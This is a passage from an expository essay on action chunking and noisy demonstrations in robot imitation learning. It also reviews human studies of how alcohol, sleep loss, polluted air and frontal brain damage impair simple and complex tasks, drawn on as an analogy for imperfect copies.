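In *action chunking*, a policy observes the situation once, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before observing again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that nearly every large robot-training effort of recent years uses it. Chunking can protect a stable system from an imitation-trained policy's bad reactions, even though acting without new observations seems likely to make errors worse.

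Suppose the system multiplies deviations by 0.9 each step on its own, and a copy has the misguided response +0.2x. The copy wrongly predicts that the system alone shrinks deviations to 0.6 of their size each step. With its own response added, it predicts that they shrink to 0.8 of their size, so the responses it plans shrink at the same rate. A deviation of 1 mm develops as follows.

| Actions carried out per look | Deviation after 40 steps |
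|---|---|
| 1 | 45 mm |
| 5 | 2.4 mm |
| 10 | 0.5 mm |
| 20 | 0.1 mm |

A copy that takes one action per observation repeats its mistake at every step, whereas during a long chunk of actions the bad response dies out and the system's own stability determines what happens.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The proof assumes an open-loop stable system, a policy whose actions do not change too steeply with the state, and a copy that would stabilise the system it implicitly predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. If the chunks are also long enough, the copy's total squared error in use is at most a constant times its squared error on the recordings, however long the task. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe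 stability and steepness.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on one of the hard stable systems described above. They trained copies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions, all with a training error of at most one in a million. In use, the deviations of the copy that took a new observation at every step could still grow exponentially, and longer chunks limited the growth. They then tested a simulated robot arm that must hang up a tool. Success rose steeply as the arm carried out slightly longer chunks, then declined when it went too long without a new observation. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action helped much less. Chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal that is unstable without constant control.

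Researchers dispute how well the theorem explains chunking on real robot tasks. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to robot actions in twelve simulated tasks and measured whether the resulting deviations grew. Most of the measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage. Giving the policy a new observation at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. These results are evidence against the idea that robots usually benefit from a stable system that absorbs their errors. But the growth was mild. In three of the tasks, the median growth rate along the demonstrations was equivalent to about 25 to 50 percent over 24 steps, well below the theorem's 5 percent a step. Most growth came early, so projecting these rates over hundreds of steps would exaggerate the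 danger.

Lazzati and colleagues explain the benefit of chunking differently. On 90 simulated household-style tasks, a policy that chose a new action at every step, using an observation from several steps earlier, did as well as chunking. People react with a delay, and the researchers could predict a demonstrator's action best from what the robot had observed ten steps before. They agree that acting on older observations reduces compounding error. In other tasks the delay did not explain the whole benefit, and they attribute the rest to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns many relations between past observations and present actions.

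### Demonstrations that include disturbances

When a system is unstable on its own, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple method in which the builder adds random noise to the actions the machine carries out while the expert acts, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off its path, and the recordings then show how the expert brings it back. In the broom example, the tilt is no longer always zero, so the learner can see the response −0.3x.

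They proved that the copy's squared error in use then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The proof requires that the expert keeps the system stable, that the system and the policies respond smoothly, and that the noise is not too large. The learner also needs some undisturbed runs, because noisy runs alone can cover the exact path poorly. The noise doesn't have to explore every direction equally, because it moves the machine furthest in the directions where the system magnifies disturbances most. The learner therefore gets the most examples of correction where it most needs them.

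In 300-step runs on HalfCheetah, this did much better than plain cloning and about as well as DAgger and a related method, DART, both of which collected data in five rounds. Larger noise worked better, up to a limit. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one ruined performance, which fits the earlier finding that a careless demonstrator is hard to copy.

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) is a mathematical study of keeping a plasma stable from partial measurements. In this setting, a cloned controller's error can grow exponentially, but the growth is at most polynomial if the error is small in the situations that the controller itself reaches.

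### Nearly equal loss, very different reward

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) shows the same sensitivity during ordinary training. Block and colleagues cloned a trained expert in Walker2d, the simulated walking figure, over runs of 1,000 steps. Neural networks learn through many small updates to their weights, each based on a random batch of examples (32 in this case). For part of the training, they saved a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, after every update and tested each one. From one update to the next, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum, while the imitation loss changed by less than 1 percent of its range. For many pairs of checkpoints, the one with the lower loss also had the lower reward.

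Block and colleagues trace the swings to the randomness of the training batches. Each batch changes the weights slightly, and the effect on the walking figure grows over 1,000 steps. They compare this to a cliff. If the expert walks close to the point of overbalancing, a tiny change in the weights hardly alters the average action but makes the figure fall. A shortage of data did not cause the swings, since they continued when the researchers supplied fresh recordings at every update. The network was also not too weak, because it could represent the expert exactly.

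The best remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. After each update, the averaged weights θ̃ move a small fraction γ of the way towards the latest weights θ:

θ̃_new = (1 − γ)·θ̃_old + γ·θ_latest.

The random nudges largely cancel out, so the average stays further from the cliff. The table gives rewards during the middle half of training as a share of the expert's reward. "Swing" is the difference between the best and worst checkpoints.

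| Task and type of network | Mean reward | Swing | Mean reward with averaging | Swing with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, transformer | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Walker2d, plain network | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Hopper, plain network | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, plain network | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Ant, plain network | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid, plain network | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

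For the Walker2d transformer, the final imitation loss was 0.013 with or without averaging, so the loss did not reflect the improvement. Sensitivity also varied greatly between tasks, and more complex tasks were not always more fragile. Humanoid has a more complicated body than Walker2d, yet its rewards hardly changed. Gradually shrinking the updates also reduced the swings, and most of the Walker2d copies matched the expert by the end of training.

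Block and colleagues found a related effect in small language models trained on children's stories. Neighbouring checkpoints often began a story identically and then continued it differently. But the study measured only how much the stories differed, not whether they got worse.

Imitation loss was a better guide when differences in fidelity were larger. The researchers trained the same plain network, without averaging, on different numbers of Walker2d recordings, with the following final results.

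| Recorded runs | Imitation loss | Reward (share of expert's) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 1.00 |

In this task, usefulness rose steadily as the gap narrowed, and the copy matched the expert's reward while a measurable gap remained. This is evidence against the idea that a copy is worth little until the gap almost closes. But copies with the same loss can earn very different rewards. A smaller network trained on all 900 recorded runs had a final loss of 0.050 and matched the expert's reward, whereas the larger network trained on 50 runs had a lower loss but earned only 0.55. A builder can use imitation loss to tell a poor copy from a good one of the same design, but has to run the copies in the task to choose between two close ones or two different designs.

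## How much does mild impairment cost people on simple and complex tasks?

The hypothesis about imperfect copies assumes that mildly impaired people lose much of their usefulness on complex tasks. Researchers can test this directly by giving healthy volunteers a measured dose of alcohol and comparing how they perform with how they perform sober. They measure blood alcohol in grams per litre. The legal limit for driving is 0.5 g/L in most countries, often written as 0.05 percent, but it is 0.2 g/L in Sweden and 0.8 g/L in the UK.

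### Alcohol in the laboratory

In the double-blind study *Alcohol calibration of tests measuring skills related to car driving*, Jongen, Vuurman and colleagues (2014) gave 24 healthy young adults a placebo and three doses of alcohol over two days. The doses were meant to produce blood alcohol concentrations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 g/L. The volunteers took the same eight tests at each level. Four of the results follow.

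| Test | Placebo | 0.2 g/L | 0.5 g/L | 0.8 g/L | Effect size at 0.8 g/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction: press a button when a counter starts | 261 ms | 268 ms | 275 ms | 286 ms | 0.68 |
| Divided attention: keep a bar centred while watching 24 displays for the digit 2 | 1,873 ms | 1,996 ms | 1,988 ms | 2,082 ms | 0.65 |
| Symbol coding: correct matches in three minutes | 99.2 | 100.8 | 97.8 | 93.3 | 0.41 |
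| Crossing out numbers and letters alternately, in order | 28.1 s | 27.8 s | 26.7 s | 27.8 s | −0.04 |

The *effect size* is the average change divided by the typical spread between people's scores, with harm counted as positive. The largest effect in the study, 1.50, was on standing still with the eyes open, which is a simple task. Alcohol did not measurably slow people when they alternated between numbers and letters, which takes more thought.

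Test length may explain part of this. The reaction and divided-attention tests last 10 and 12 minutes, whereas the alternation test takes about three, and a slightly drunk person can perhaps make an extra effort for that long. But the longest test, 25 minutes of responding to arrows, showed no clear slowing until 0.8 g/L, so length can't be the whole explanation.

### How the scale can create a complexity effect

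The first two rows of the table look quite different depending on how one expresses the slowing at 0.8 g/L.

| Scale | Simple reaction | Divided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 25 ms | 209 ms |
| Extra time as a share of the placebo time | 9% | 11% |
| Effect size | 0.68 | 0.65 |

In milliseconds, alcohol appears to slow people eight times as much on the complex task, a divided-attention test, as on the simple one. The percentage slowdowns are nearly equal because everyone takes longer on the complex task. People also differ more on it, by about 300 milliseconds compared with a little over 30 on the simple task. Dividing the slowdowns by these spreads removes the apparent effect of complexity, and the resulting effect size is very slightly larger for the simple task.

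The right scale depends on the task. For a driver who has to brake, the delay in milliseconds matters, because a car at 100 km/h travels 5.8 metres in 209 milliseconds and 0.7 metres in 25. For a clerk who repeats one operation all day, the percentage gives the lost output. The effect size mostly measures how easily a researcher could detect the change against ordinary differences between people, and has no fixed relation to what the change costs an employer.

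### Which skills fail first

Older reviews found that demanding tasks are more sensitive to alcohol. Nixon (1995), in *Assessing Cognitive Impairment*, describes two of them. The first covered 158 studies from 1940 to 1985 and found divided attention the most sensitive measure, with 60 percent of studies detecting impairment at or below 0.5 g/L. The second covered 148 studies from 1985 to 1993 and concluded that alcohol impairs tasks that need attention and effort more than automatic ones, and that impairment rises linearly with dose over a wide range.

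In 2013 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adapted a table from a review of laboratory and simulator studies. For each skill, the table gives the lowest alcohol level at which at least half of the tests showed consistent impairment.

| Skill | Blood alcohol (g/L) |
|---|---|
| Keeping in lane in a simulator; divided attention | Under 0.1 |
| Vigilance | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Perception; visual functions | 0.4 to 0.5 |
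| Tracking a moving target | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Cognitive tasks; choosing between responses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Simple reaction | 1.0 |

The top and bottom rows fit the idea that complex tasks fail first. The middle rows fit it less well, since vigilance (watching for a rare signal) is monotonous but fails before the cognitive tasks. The table gives the dose at which a loss becomes detectable, which may be far from the dose at which it becomes large enough to matter. Even the order is uncertain, because Jongen and colleagues detected slower simple reactions at 0.5 g/L, half the level in the last row.

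*Effects of Consuming a Low Dose of Alcohol*, a simulated-driving study, notes that researchers report more impairment as driving becomes more complex, for example when the driver must also do a second task. A simulated drive on an easy road may therefore not show the effect of a small dose.

*Dose-Related Effects of Alcohol on Cognitive Functioning* (Dry, Burns and colleagues, 2012) tested different mental skills in the same 56 experienced drinkers. Half drank vodka and orange juice at hourly intervals, and half drank plain juice and knew it had no alcohol. The effect sizes compare the two groups at each stage.

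| Test | 0.48 g/L | 0.82 g/L | 1.0 g/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a habitual response | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Working memory: keeping track of designs already chosen | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Time needed to see a simple difference | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Visual processing with divided attention | 0.36 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Joining numbers and letters alternately | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Planning a short route through 70 points | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

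Route planning is probably the most complex task in the set, but alcohol affected it least. The losses were never statistically significant, although groups of 28 people are too small to rule out a moderate loss. Alcohol impaired working memory badly. Complexity evidently covers several kinds of demand, and alcohol affects some of them much more than others.

The relation between dose and harm also varies from skill to skill. Holding back a response fits the hypothesis best, since the lowest dose did all the damage and doubling it added none. In Jongen and colleagues' study, simple reaction times rose almost in proportion to the dose, by 7, 14 and 25 milliseconds. In the same study's symbol-coding test, volunteers lost almost no output at 0.5 g/L and about 6 percent at 0.8, so harm rose faster than the dose. Neither study shows that the first trace of alcohol does much harm. Dry and colleagues'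 lowest dose was already close to the usual driving limit, and Jongen and colleagues found a clear effect at 0.2 g/L in only a few measures. One of these was divided attention, where responses slowed by 123 milliseconds at 0.2 g/L and 209 at 0.8, but the uncertainty range for the first figure is 1 to 245.

### Managers who act as fast but plan worse

Most laboratory tests last minutes and have a right answer, unlike a manager's job. In *Alcohol and managerial performance* (Streufert, Pogash and colleagues, 1994), 48 managers ran a simulated organisation for two days, through normal periods and emergencies. The study was double-blind and compared each manager's performance after a placebo and after alcohol, at levels equivalent to 0.5 and 1.0 g/L in the blood.

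The managers' strategy and planning got worse at both alcohol levels. The speed and frequency of their actions changed only at the higher level, and one simpler part of the job improved slightly at the lower level. The researchers suggest that alcohol may have narrowed the managers' attention, or that managers who felt impaired tried harder.

This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. A manager at 0.5 g/L makes as many decisions as usual, and just as quickly, but is worse at connecting one decision with the next. An employer who only counted decisions would not notice the impairment. The result shows which parts of the job suffered at a given dose, but not what the poorer plans would have cost a real company.

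An earlier study in the series, *Alcohol and Complex Functioning* (Streufert, Pogash and colleagues, 1993), gave 25 managers enough alcohol to reach nearly 1.0 g/L partway through a six-hour simulation. The managers approached problems more narrowly after drinking, but their ability to integrate decisions into a strategy fell only once their alcohol levels had started to decline. On simpler tests, performance usually recovers. *Temporal Dynamics of Subtle Cognitive Change* (Dyer, Barbey and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 young adults up to eight times a day and found that scores returned to normal as the alcohol wore off.

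In a third study, *Alcohol Hangover and Managerial Effectiveness*, participants drank to 1.0 g/L in the evening and did a management simulation the next morning, with no alcohol left in their breath. They felt ill and rated their own performance as impaired, but their decisions were no worse on several validated measures. *A systematic review of the next-day effects of heavy alcohol consumption* lists six realistic simulations. Two of the three driving studies found that hungover people strayed further from their course, but hangovers had no clear effect on managing, diagnosing a mechanical failure aboard a simulated ship or taking an academic entrance examination.

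### Crash risk

Laboratory scores are a weak guide to performance on the road. In *A neuropsychological instrument measuring age-related cerebral decline in older drivers*, Vaucher, Cardoso and colleagues (2014) developed computer tests that could detect 0.5 g/L of alcohol in young volunteers. But among older drivers, the scores explained only about 5 percent of the differences in on-road performance.

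Crash studies measure the outcome itself, using a *case-control* design that compares the alcohol levels of drivers who have crashed with those of similar drivers who haven't. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) reports a study in Virginia Beach, where research teams went to crashes at all hours for 20 months and breath-tested 3,353 of the drivers. A week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same time of day and tested drivers passing in the same direction, 6,868 in all. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (Blomberg, Peck and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier study that used the same method for 2,871 crashes in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale. The table gives the risk of a crash relative to a sober driver's. The first column of results gives the earlier study's figures as reported by the NTSB.

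| Blood alcohol (g/L) | Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale | Virginia Beach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.07 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 3.93 |
| 1.0 | Nearly 5 | 5.64 |
| 1.5 | | 12.18 |

The studies agree that crash risk rises ever more steeply with blood alcohol, but the estimates depend on the statistical method. Compton and Berning give a relative risk of 2.66 at 1.0 g/L under the earlier study's model, while the NTSB gives "nearly 5". The higher figure probably includes a correction for drivers who could not be tested, such as those who fled the scene. Compton, Blomberg and colleagues (2002), in *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving*, report that this kind of correction made the curve steeper and lowered the point where risk begins to rise to just above 0.3 g/L.

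There is little direct evidence about low doses. In Virginia Beach, 1.64 percent of drivers who had crashed had some alcohol in their breath but less than 0.5 g/L, compared with 2.01 percent of drivers who had not crashed. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the apparent safety of a driver at 0.2 g/L and the 20 percent extra risk at 0.3 g/L come largely from the curve the researchers fitted to all the data. The NTSB holds that risk rises continuously from 0.1 g/L, and attributes a similar dip in a famous 1960s study to a statistical anomaly.

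Taken at face value, the Virginia Beach curve clearly shows harm rising faster than the dose. A driver at 1.0 g/L has 464 percent more risk than a sober one, and a driver at 0.3 g/L has 20 percent more, so 30 percent of the dose produces about 4 percent of the extra risk. If imperfect copies behaved like drinking drivers, a small enough gap between copy and original would do almost no harm, contrary to the hypothesis.

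Alcohol raises the risk of a fatal crash more steeply than the risk of crashing at all. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that at 0.9 g/L, a driver's risk of fatal injury in a single-vehicle crash was 11 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 and over and 52 times for men aged 16 to 20. In the Virginia Beach data, where two-thirds of crashes damaged only property, the risk of any crash at that level was less than 5 times the sober risk. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk*, a reanalysis of the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale data, confirms that alcohol raises the risk of drivers under 21 by more than the separate effects of youth and alcohol would predict. Inexperience may be the reason, but younger drivers differ from older ones in other ways too.

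All of these estimates compare people who chose to drink with people who didn't. Matching by place and time removes many differences between the two groups, and the Virginia Beach estimates also adjust for age and sex, but not for a general taste for risk.

### A rare failure and an average day

Measured by trips completed, a fourfold crash risk barely reduces a driver's usefulness, because crashes are rare. If a sober driver crashes once in 100,000 trips, the same driver at 0.8 g/L crashes about four times, and completes 99.996 percent of trips instead of 99.999 percent. The NTSB cites an estimate that drivers make about 80 alcohol-impaired trips for every time the police catch them.

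How much the extra risk reduces a driver's usefulness depends on how bad a crash is. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1 unit and a crash loses 40,000. The expected loss from crashes is then 0.4 per trip for a sober driver, which leaves a net value of 0.6. At 0.5 g/L the expected loss rises to about 0.83 and the net value falls to 0.17, and a little below 0.6 g/L the trip is no longer worth making. If a crash lost only 400 units, a driver at 0.8 g/L would keep over 98 percent of the value of a trip.

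Mild impairment can therefore make a person useless for a job even though nearly all of their actions are as good as before. This is the pass-mark meaning of "nonlinear". The harm a crash would do sets the pass mark for driving, so we can infer little from it about whether driving is complex. Much the same is true of carrying an expensive vase down a flight of stairs, which is a simple task with a high pass mark because the vase could break.

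### How much sleep loss equals a drink?

Lost sleep is closer to the everyday idea of a capable person who is slightly off form. Dawson and Reid (1997) compared its effects with alcohol's in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*. They kept 40 people awake for 28 hours on one occasion and gave them regular alcoholic drinks on another, testing their hand-eye coordination throughout with a tracking task. After 17 hours awake, the volunteers did about as badly as they did at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.5 g/L, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 1.0 g/L.

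The comparison holds for that task, but the amount of alcohol that matches a given loss of sleep differs from one test to another. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, a sleepless night slowed simple reactions by 30 milliseconds, slightly more than Jongen and colleagues measured at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.8 g/L. Jongen and colleagues cite an experiment in which losing only part of a night's sleep slowed people by 95 milliseconds on the same kind of test. They also warn that alcohol and sleep loss can impair people in qualitatively different ways.

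Small losses of sleep add up over days. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults in four groups. Three groups were allowed four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and the fourth was kept awake for three days. Those restricted to six hours or less became as impaired as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. Lapses of attention increased almost linearly with the total time spent awake beyond about 16 hours a day.

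On this dose curve, there is no measurable impairment up to about 16 hours awake, and each extra hour after that adds about the same amount. The curve doesn't support the idea that the first slight impairment does most of the harm, but it does show that a loss too small to notice at first can become serious if nothing corrects it. The volunteers underestimated their impairment, reporting that they felt only slightly sleepy while their performance kept getting worse. The hungover managers overestimated theirs.

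### Do complex tasks suffer more from lost sleep?

Most of the evidence from tests of sleep loss contradicts the hypothesis that it harms complex tasks more than simple ones. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined 70 articles containing 147 tests of people who had been awake for up to 48 hours. The largest effect was on lapses in simple attention (0.78). The smallest was on reasoning accuracy (0.13) and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In research on safety-critical jobs, disrupted sleep also harms complex work, especially when people get four hours or less in bed, but apparently less than it harms simple tasks.

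Comparisons between different tests can mislead, so the best evidence comes from making a single task harder while keeping everything else the same. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* did this with the *n-back* task, in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item shown n places earlier. Raising n makes the task harder. Everyone did worse as n rose, but sleep loss impaired performance no more on the harder versions than on the easy ones. Sleep loss also affected sustained attention more than working memory.

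Other experiments found similar results. In the study that found reactions 30 milliseconds slower, a sleepless night had no significant effect on the n-back task or on symbol coding. On several other tests, the volunteers answered faster after the sleepless night than when rested, and no less accurately. They had taken the rested tests first, so practice may have hidden some harm. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* used very short smartphone tests and also found the largest effect on simple attention.

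Learning is an exception. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses, found an effect on memory of 0.62 when people lost sleep before learning something and 0.28 when they lost it afterwards. The first figure is not far below the one for lapses in attention. An older meta-analysis, *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), pooled 19 studies with 1,932 people and found that lost sleep affected mood more than thinking or movement. It also found that partial sleep loss did more harm than total sleep loss, which is hard to explain if harm simply increases with the amount of sleep lost, and may reflect differences between the studies.

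One explanation for why sleepiness hurts performance more on simple tasks is that sleepy people have brief lapses in which they don't respond at all, and a long, dull test gives these lapses more time to occur. A harder task may interest people enough to hold off sleep for a while. If so, the meta-analyses measure the effect of boredom as well as simplicity.

Pooling tests scored in seconds, errors and points requires converting them all to effect sizes, which divide each change in score by the spread between people. This can change which tasks appear to suffer most. Suppose that after a bad night the insurance office's handlers settle 2 percentage points fewer of their difficult claims correctly, and 1 point fewer of their routine ones. If the spread between handlers is 10 points on difficult claims and 1 point on routine ones, the effect sizes are 0.2 and 1.0. The effect then looks five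 times as large on routine claims, although accuracy fell twice as much on difficult ones.

Researchers have also refined the simple test to make it more sensitive to sleep loss. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing sensitivity of the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) to sleep loss*, looked for the scores and test lengths that show the largest effect. A reasoning test that nobody has refined this way will tend to show a smaller effect. Neither point explains the n-back result, however, because that study used one test throughout.

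Complex work may suffer after a sleepless night even if reasoning does not, because most complex jobs also require a lot of simple attention. A tired claims handler might reason well about liability but misread the date on the policy, and if nobody notices the error, it spoils the settlement as much as bad reasoning would.

### Sleepless interns and programmers

Field studies of demanding jobs report larger losses than we would expect from the reasoning tests. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned hospital interns to either the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, or a schedule with no such shifts and fewer hours a week. Observers followed the interns and recorded their errors over 2,203 patient-days.

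| Errors by interns per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All serious errors | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Serious errors of diagnosis | 18.6 | 3.3 |

Serious errors were 36 percent more common on the traditional schedule, and serious diagnostic errors were more than five times as common. Diagnosis is arguably the most complex part of the job, so the larger increase there seems to strongly support the hypothesis. But the traditional schedule added only about 15 diagnostic errors per 1,000 patient-days, and the interns still did most of their work properly. Whether 15 extra errors are tolerable depends on how each one affects the patient and how many a senior doctor catches.

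A larger trial by Landrigan and others (2020), in six paediatric intensive care units, got the opposite result. Doctors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts made serious errors more often than those on the traditional one. They also had more patients each, and the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Better rest evidently does not guarantee fewer errors if the new schedule adds to the workload, and the first trial's figures may not apply to other hospitals.

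*Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 students who wrote software, some after a night without sleep and the others after sleeping normally. The sleepless group's programs were about 50 percent worse in quality, as judged by whether the software did what it was supposed to do. These students also corrected more syntax mistakes.

This is the clearest example of one bad night halving the value of complex work. But the students were novices, the groups were small, and assignment to them was not fully random. The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss. A program either passes or fails each test of its behaviour, so a misplaced condition can lower the score as much as a missing feature. A skilled colleague might repair such a program in minutes, so one that scored half as well could still have most of the value.

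### Chess players in bad air

Chess allows researchers to grade each decision in a long task separately. In *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023) placed air monitors at chess tournaments and used a chess engine to judge about 30,000 moves. When the concentration of fine particles rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, the probability of an erroneous move rose by about 26 percent. The effect was greater under time pressure. Players cannot choose their air from move to move, so the study avoids some of the problems of comparing drinkers with non-drinkers. However, other conditions in the hall could change along with the particles.

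The rise in errors is again relative. A player who normally errs on one move in 20 would err on about one in 16. As in any task with many steps, the extra errors add up. The average number of errors goes from 2 to about 2.5 over 40 moves, and from 4 to about 5 over 80. If errors were independent, the share of 40-move games without any would fall from 13 percent to 7.

The effect of polluted air on a player's results depends on whether the opponent breathes it too. In the tournament, both players breathe the same air and every game splits one point between them, so the average score does not change. If only one player breathed the polluted air, that player would probably lose more games, because the opponent could take advantage of the extra mistakes.

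## Why do some people with near-normal test scores fail at everyday work?

Alcohol and lost sleep make people slightly worse at many things for a few hours or days. After a brain injury, some patients do well on almost every test a psychologist gives them but cannot hold a job. If their loss is small, these patients are the strongest human evidence that a slight loss of ability can leave a person unable to do useful work.

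### The patient EVR

The best-known case is EVR, a man Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful professional, happily married and careful in his affairs. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour, which left damage on both sides of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that EVR then lost his work because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, his marriage ended, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet his scores were normal or superior on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and *executive function* (skills such as planning, switching between tasks and holding back a habitual response).

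EVR also still knew how people ought to behave. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) cites a study in which he performed normally on a test that involved predicting what happens next in cartoons and in an interview about moral problems.

His trouble seems to have been with open-ended choices, where nobody sets out the options or says when a decision is due. Patients with similar damage have the same trouble in the laboratory. According to Schneider and Koenigs, they struggled to produce a workable savings plan. In a mock search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and came up with fewer workable solutions.

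In the *Iowa Gambling Task*, people draw cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two of the decks lose money in the long run, but keeping a running total for each deck is too hard. Healthy people gradually come to avoid the losing decks, and they start to sweat slightly before drawing from one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the losing decks and do not show this response. Blair and Cipolotti add that the losing decks offer the larger rewards, so a bad choice can look attractive each time and cause harm only when repeated.

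Most standard tests don't require such choices. A common explanation for the high scores, mentioned in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Tranel et al., 2007), is that laboratory tasks supply structure and guidance that real life does not. The examiner says what to do and when to start, then moves on to the next item. A standard test resembles an open-loop test of a copying agent in that a bad answer to one question does not change the next. Outside the tests, EVR had to live with the results of his earlier choices.

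### Shopping as a test

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients with head injuries that involved the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests of frontal-lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two new tests, the Six Elements Test, done indoors, and the Multiple Errands Test, done in a shopping area. Each test gave them several fairly simple tasks to fit into 15 to 30 minutes, and they usually had difficulty because they spent too long on one task and neglected the others.

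Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. A shopper who plans to buy bread and then post a letter has to remember the letter while in the bakery, where nothing suggests it.

Tranel and colleagues repeated both tests with larger groups. Their version of the Multiple Errands Test sent people to a shopping mall with 11 tasks: six things to buy, four pieces of information to find and one appointment to check in. The participants also had a list of rules to follow. Observers counted four kinds of error:

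- inefficiencies, where a better strategy was available
- broken rules
- misunderstandings of what a task required
- tasks not done, or not done satisfactorily

| Group | People | Average errors in the mall |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 9 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 17 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 3.4 |

The three groups of patients did not differ significantly on the standard tests, and none of their average scores was in the impaired range. But in the mall, patients with damage like EVR's made more than twice as many errors as healthy people and completed fewer errands.

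This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears. Healthy people made 3.4 errors on average, so someone can make a few errors on a shopping trip and still have an ordinary working life. The difference between the two prefrontal groups was not statistically significant. On the Six Elements Test, patients with ventromedial damage attempted an average of 3.7 of the six tasks and healthy people 4.9, but that difference could also be due to chance. Tranel and colleagues concluded that the differences between groups were not dramatic and that neither test could reliably diagnose an individual patient.

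Two of the standard tests explained roughly 20 to 35 percent of the variation in some of the new measures. One was card sorting, in which people have to work out a rule that then changes, and the other was joining numbers and letters alternately. Intelligence and memory scores showed no significant relation to any of the new measures. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, puts more weight on the mismatch, and describes striking dissociations between multitasking tests and both card sorting and verbal fluency.

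A simple count of errors may understate the problem. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues compared 46 healthy people with a wider range of neurological patients in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (2003). The patients made more errors than the healthy people, and different kinds of errors. A scoring method that allowed for the different kinds distinguished the groups much better. Some patients mainly broke rules, while others mainly failed to complete the tasks. Many patients passed the traditional frontal-lobe tests but failed the errands, and this pattern was strongly associated with problems in their daily lives.

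The kind of error matters because a healthy shopper who takes a roundabout route still gets the shopping done. In the study by Tranel and colleagues, the patients with ventromedial damage broke rules and failed tasks especially often. Their 7.6 errors may therefore have been more serious, on average, than the healthy group's 3.4.

### Failing to notice a mistake

LG, a 56-year-old man who also had ventromedial damage, shows how an ordinary slip can become a failure. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes a test in which he had to walk from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He started on the right route, got distracted, and turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have been. Frequent reminders of his goal solved the problem.

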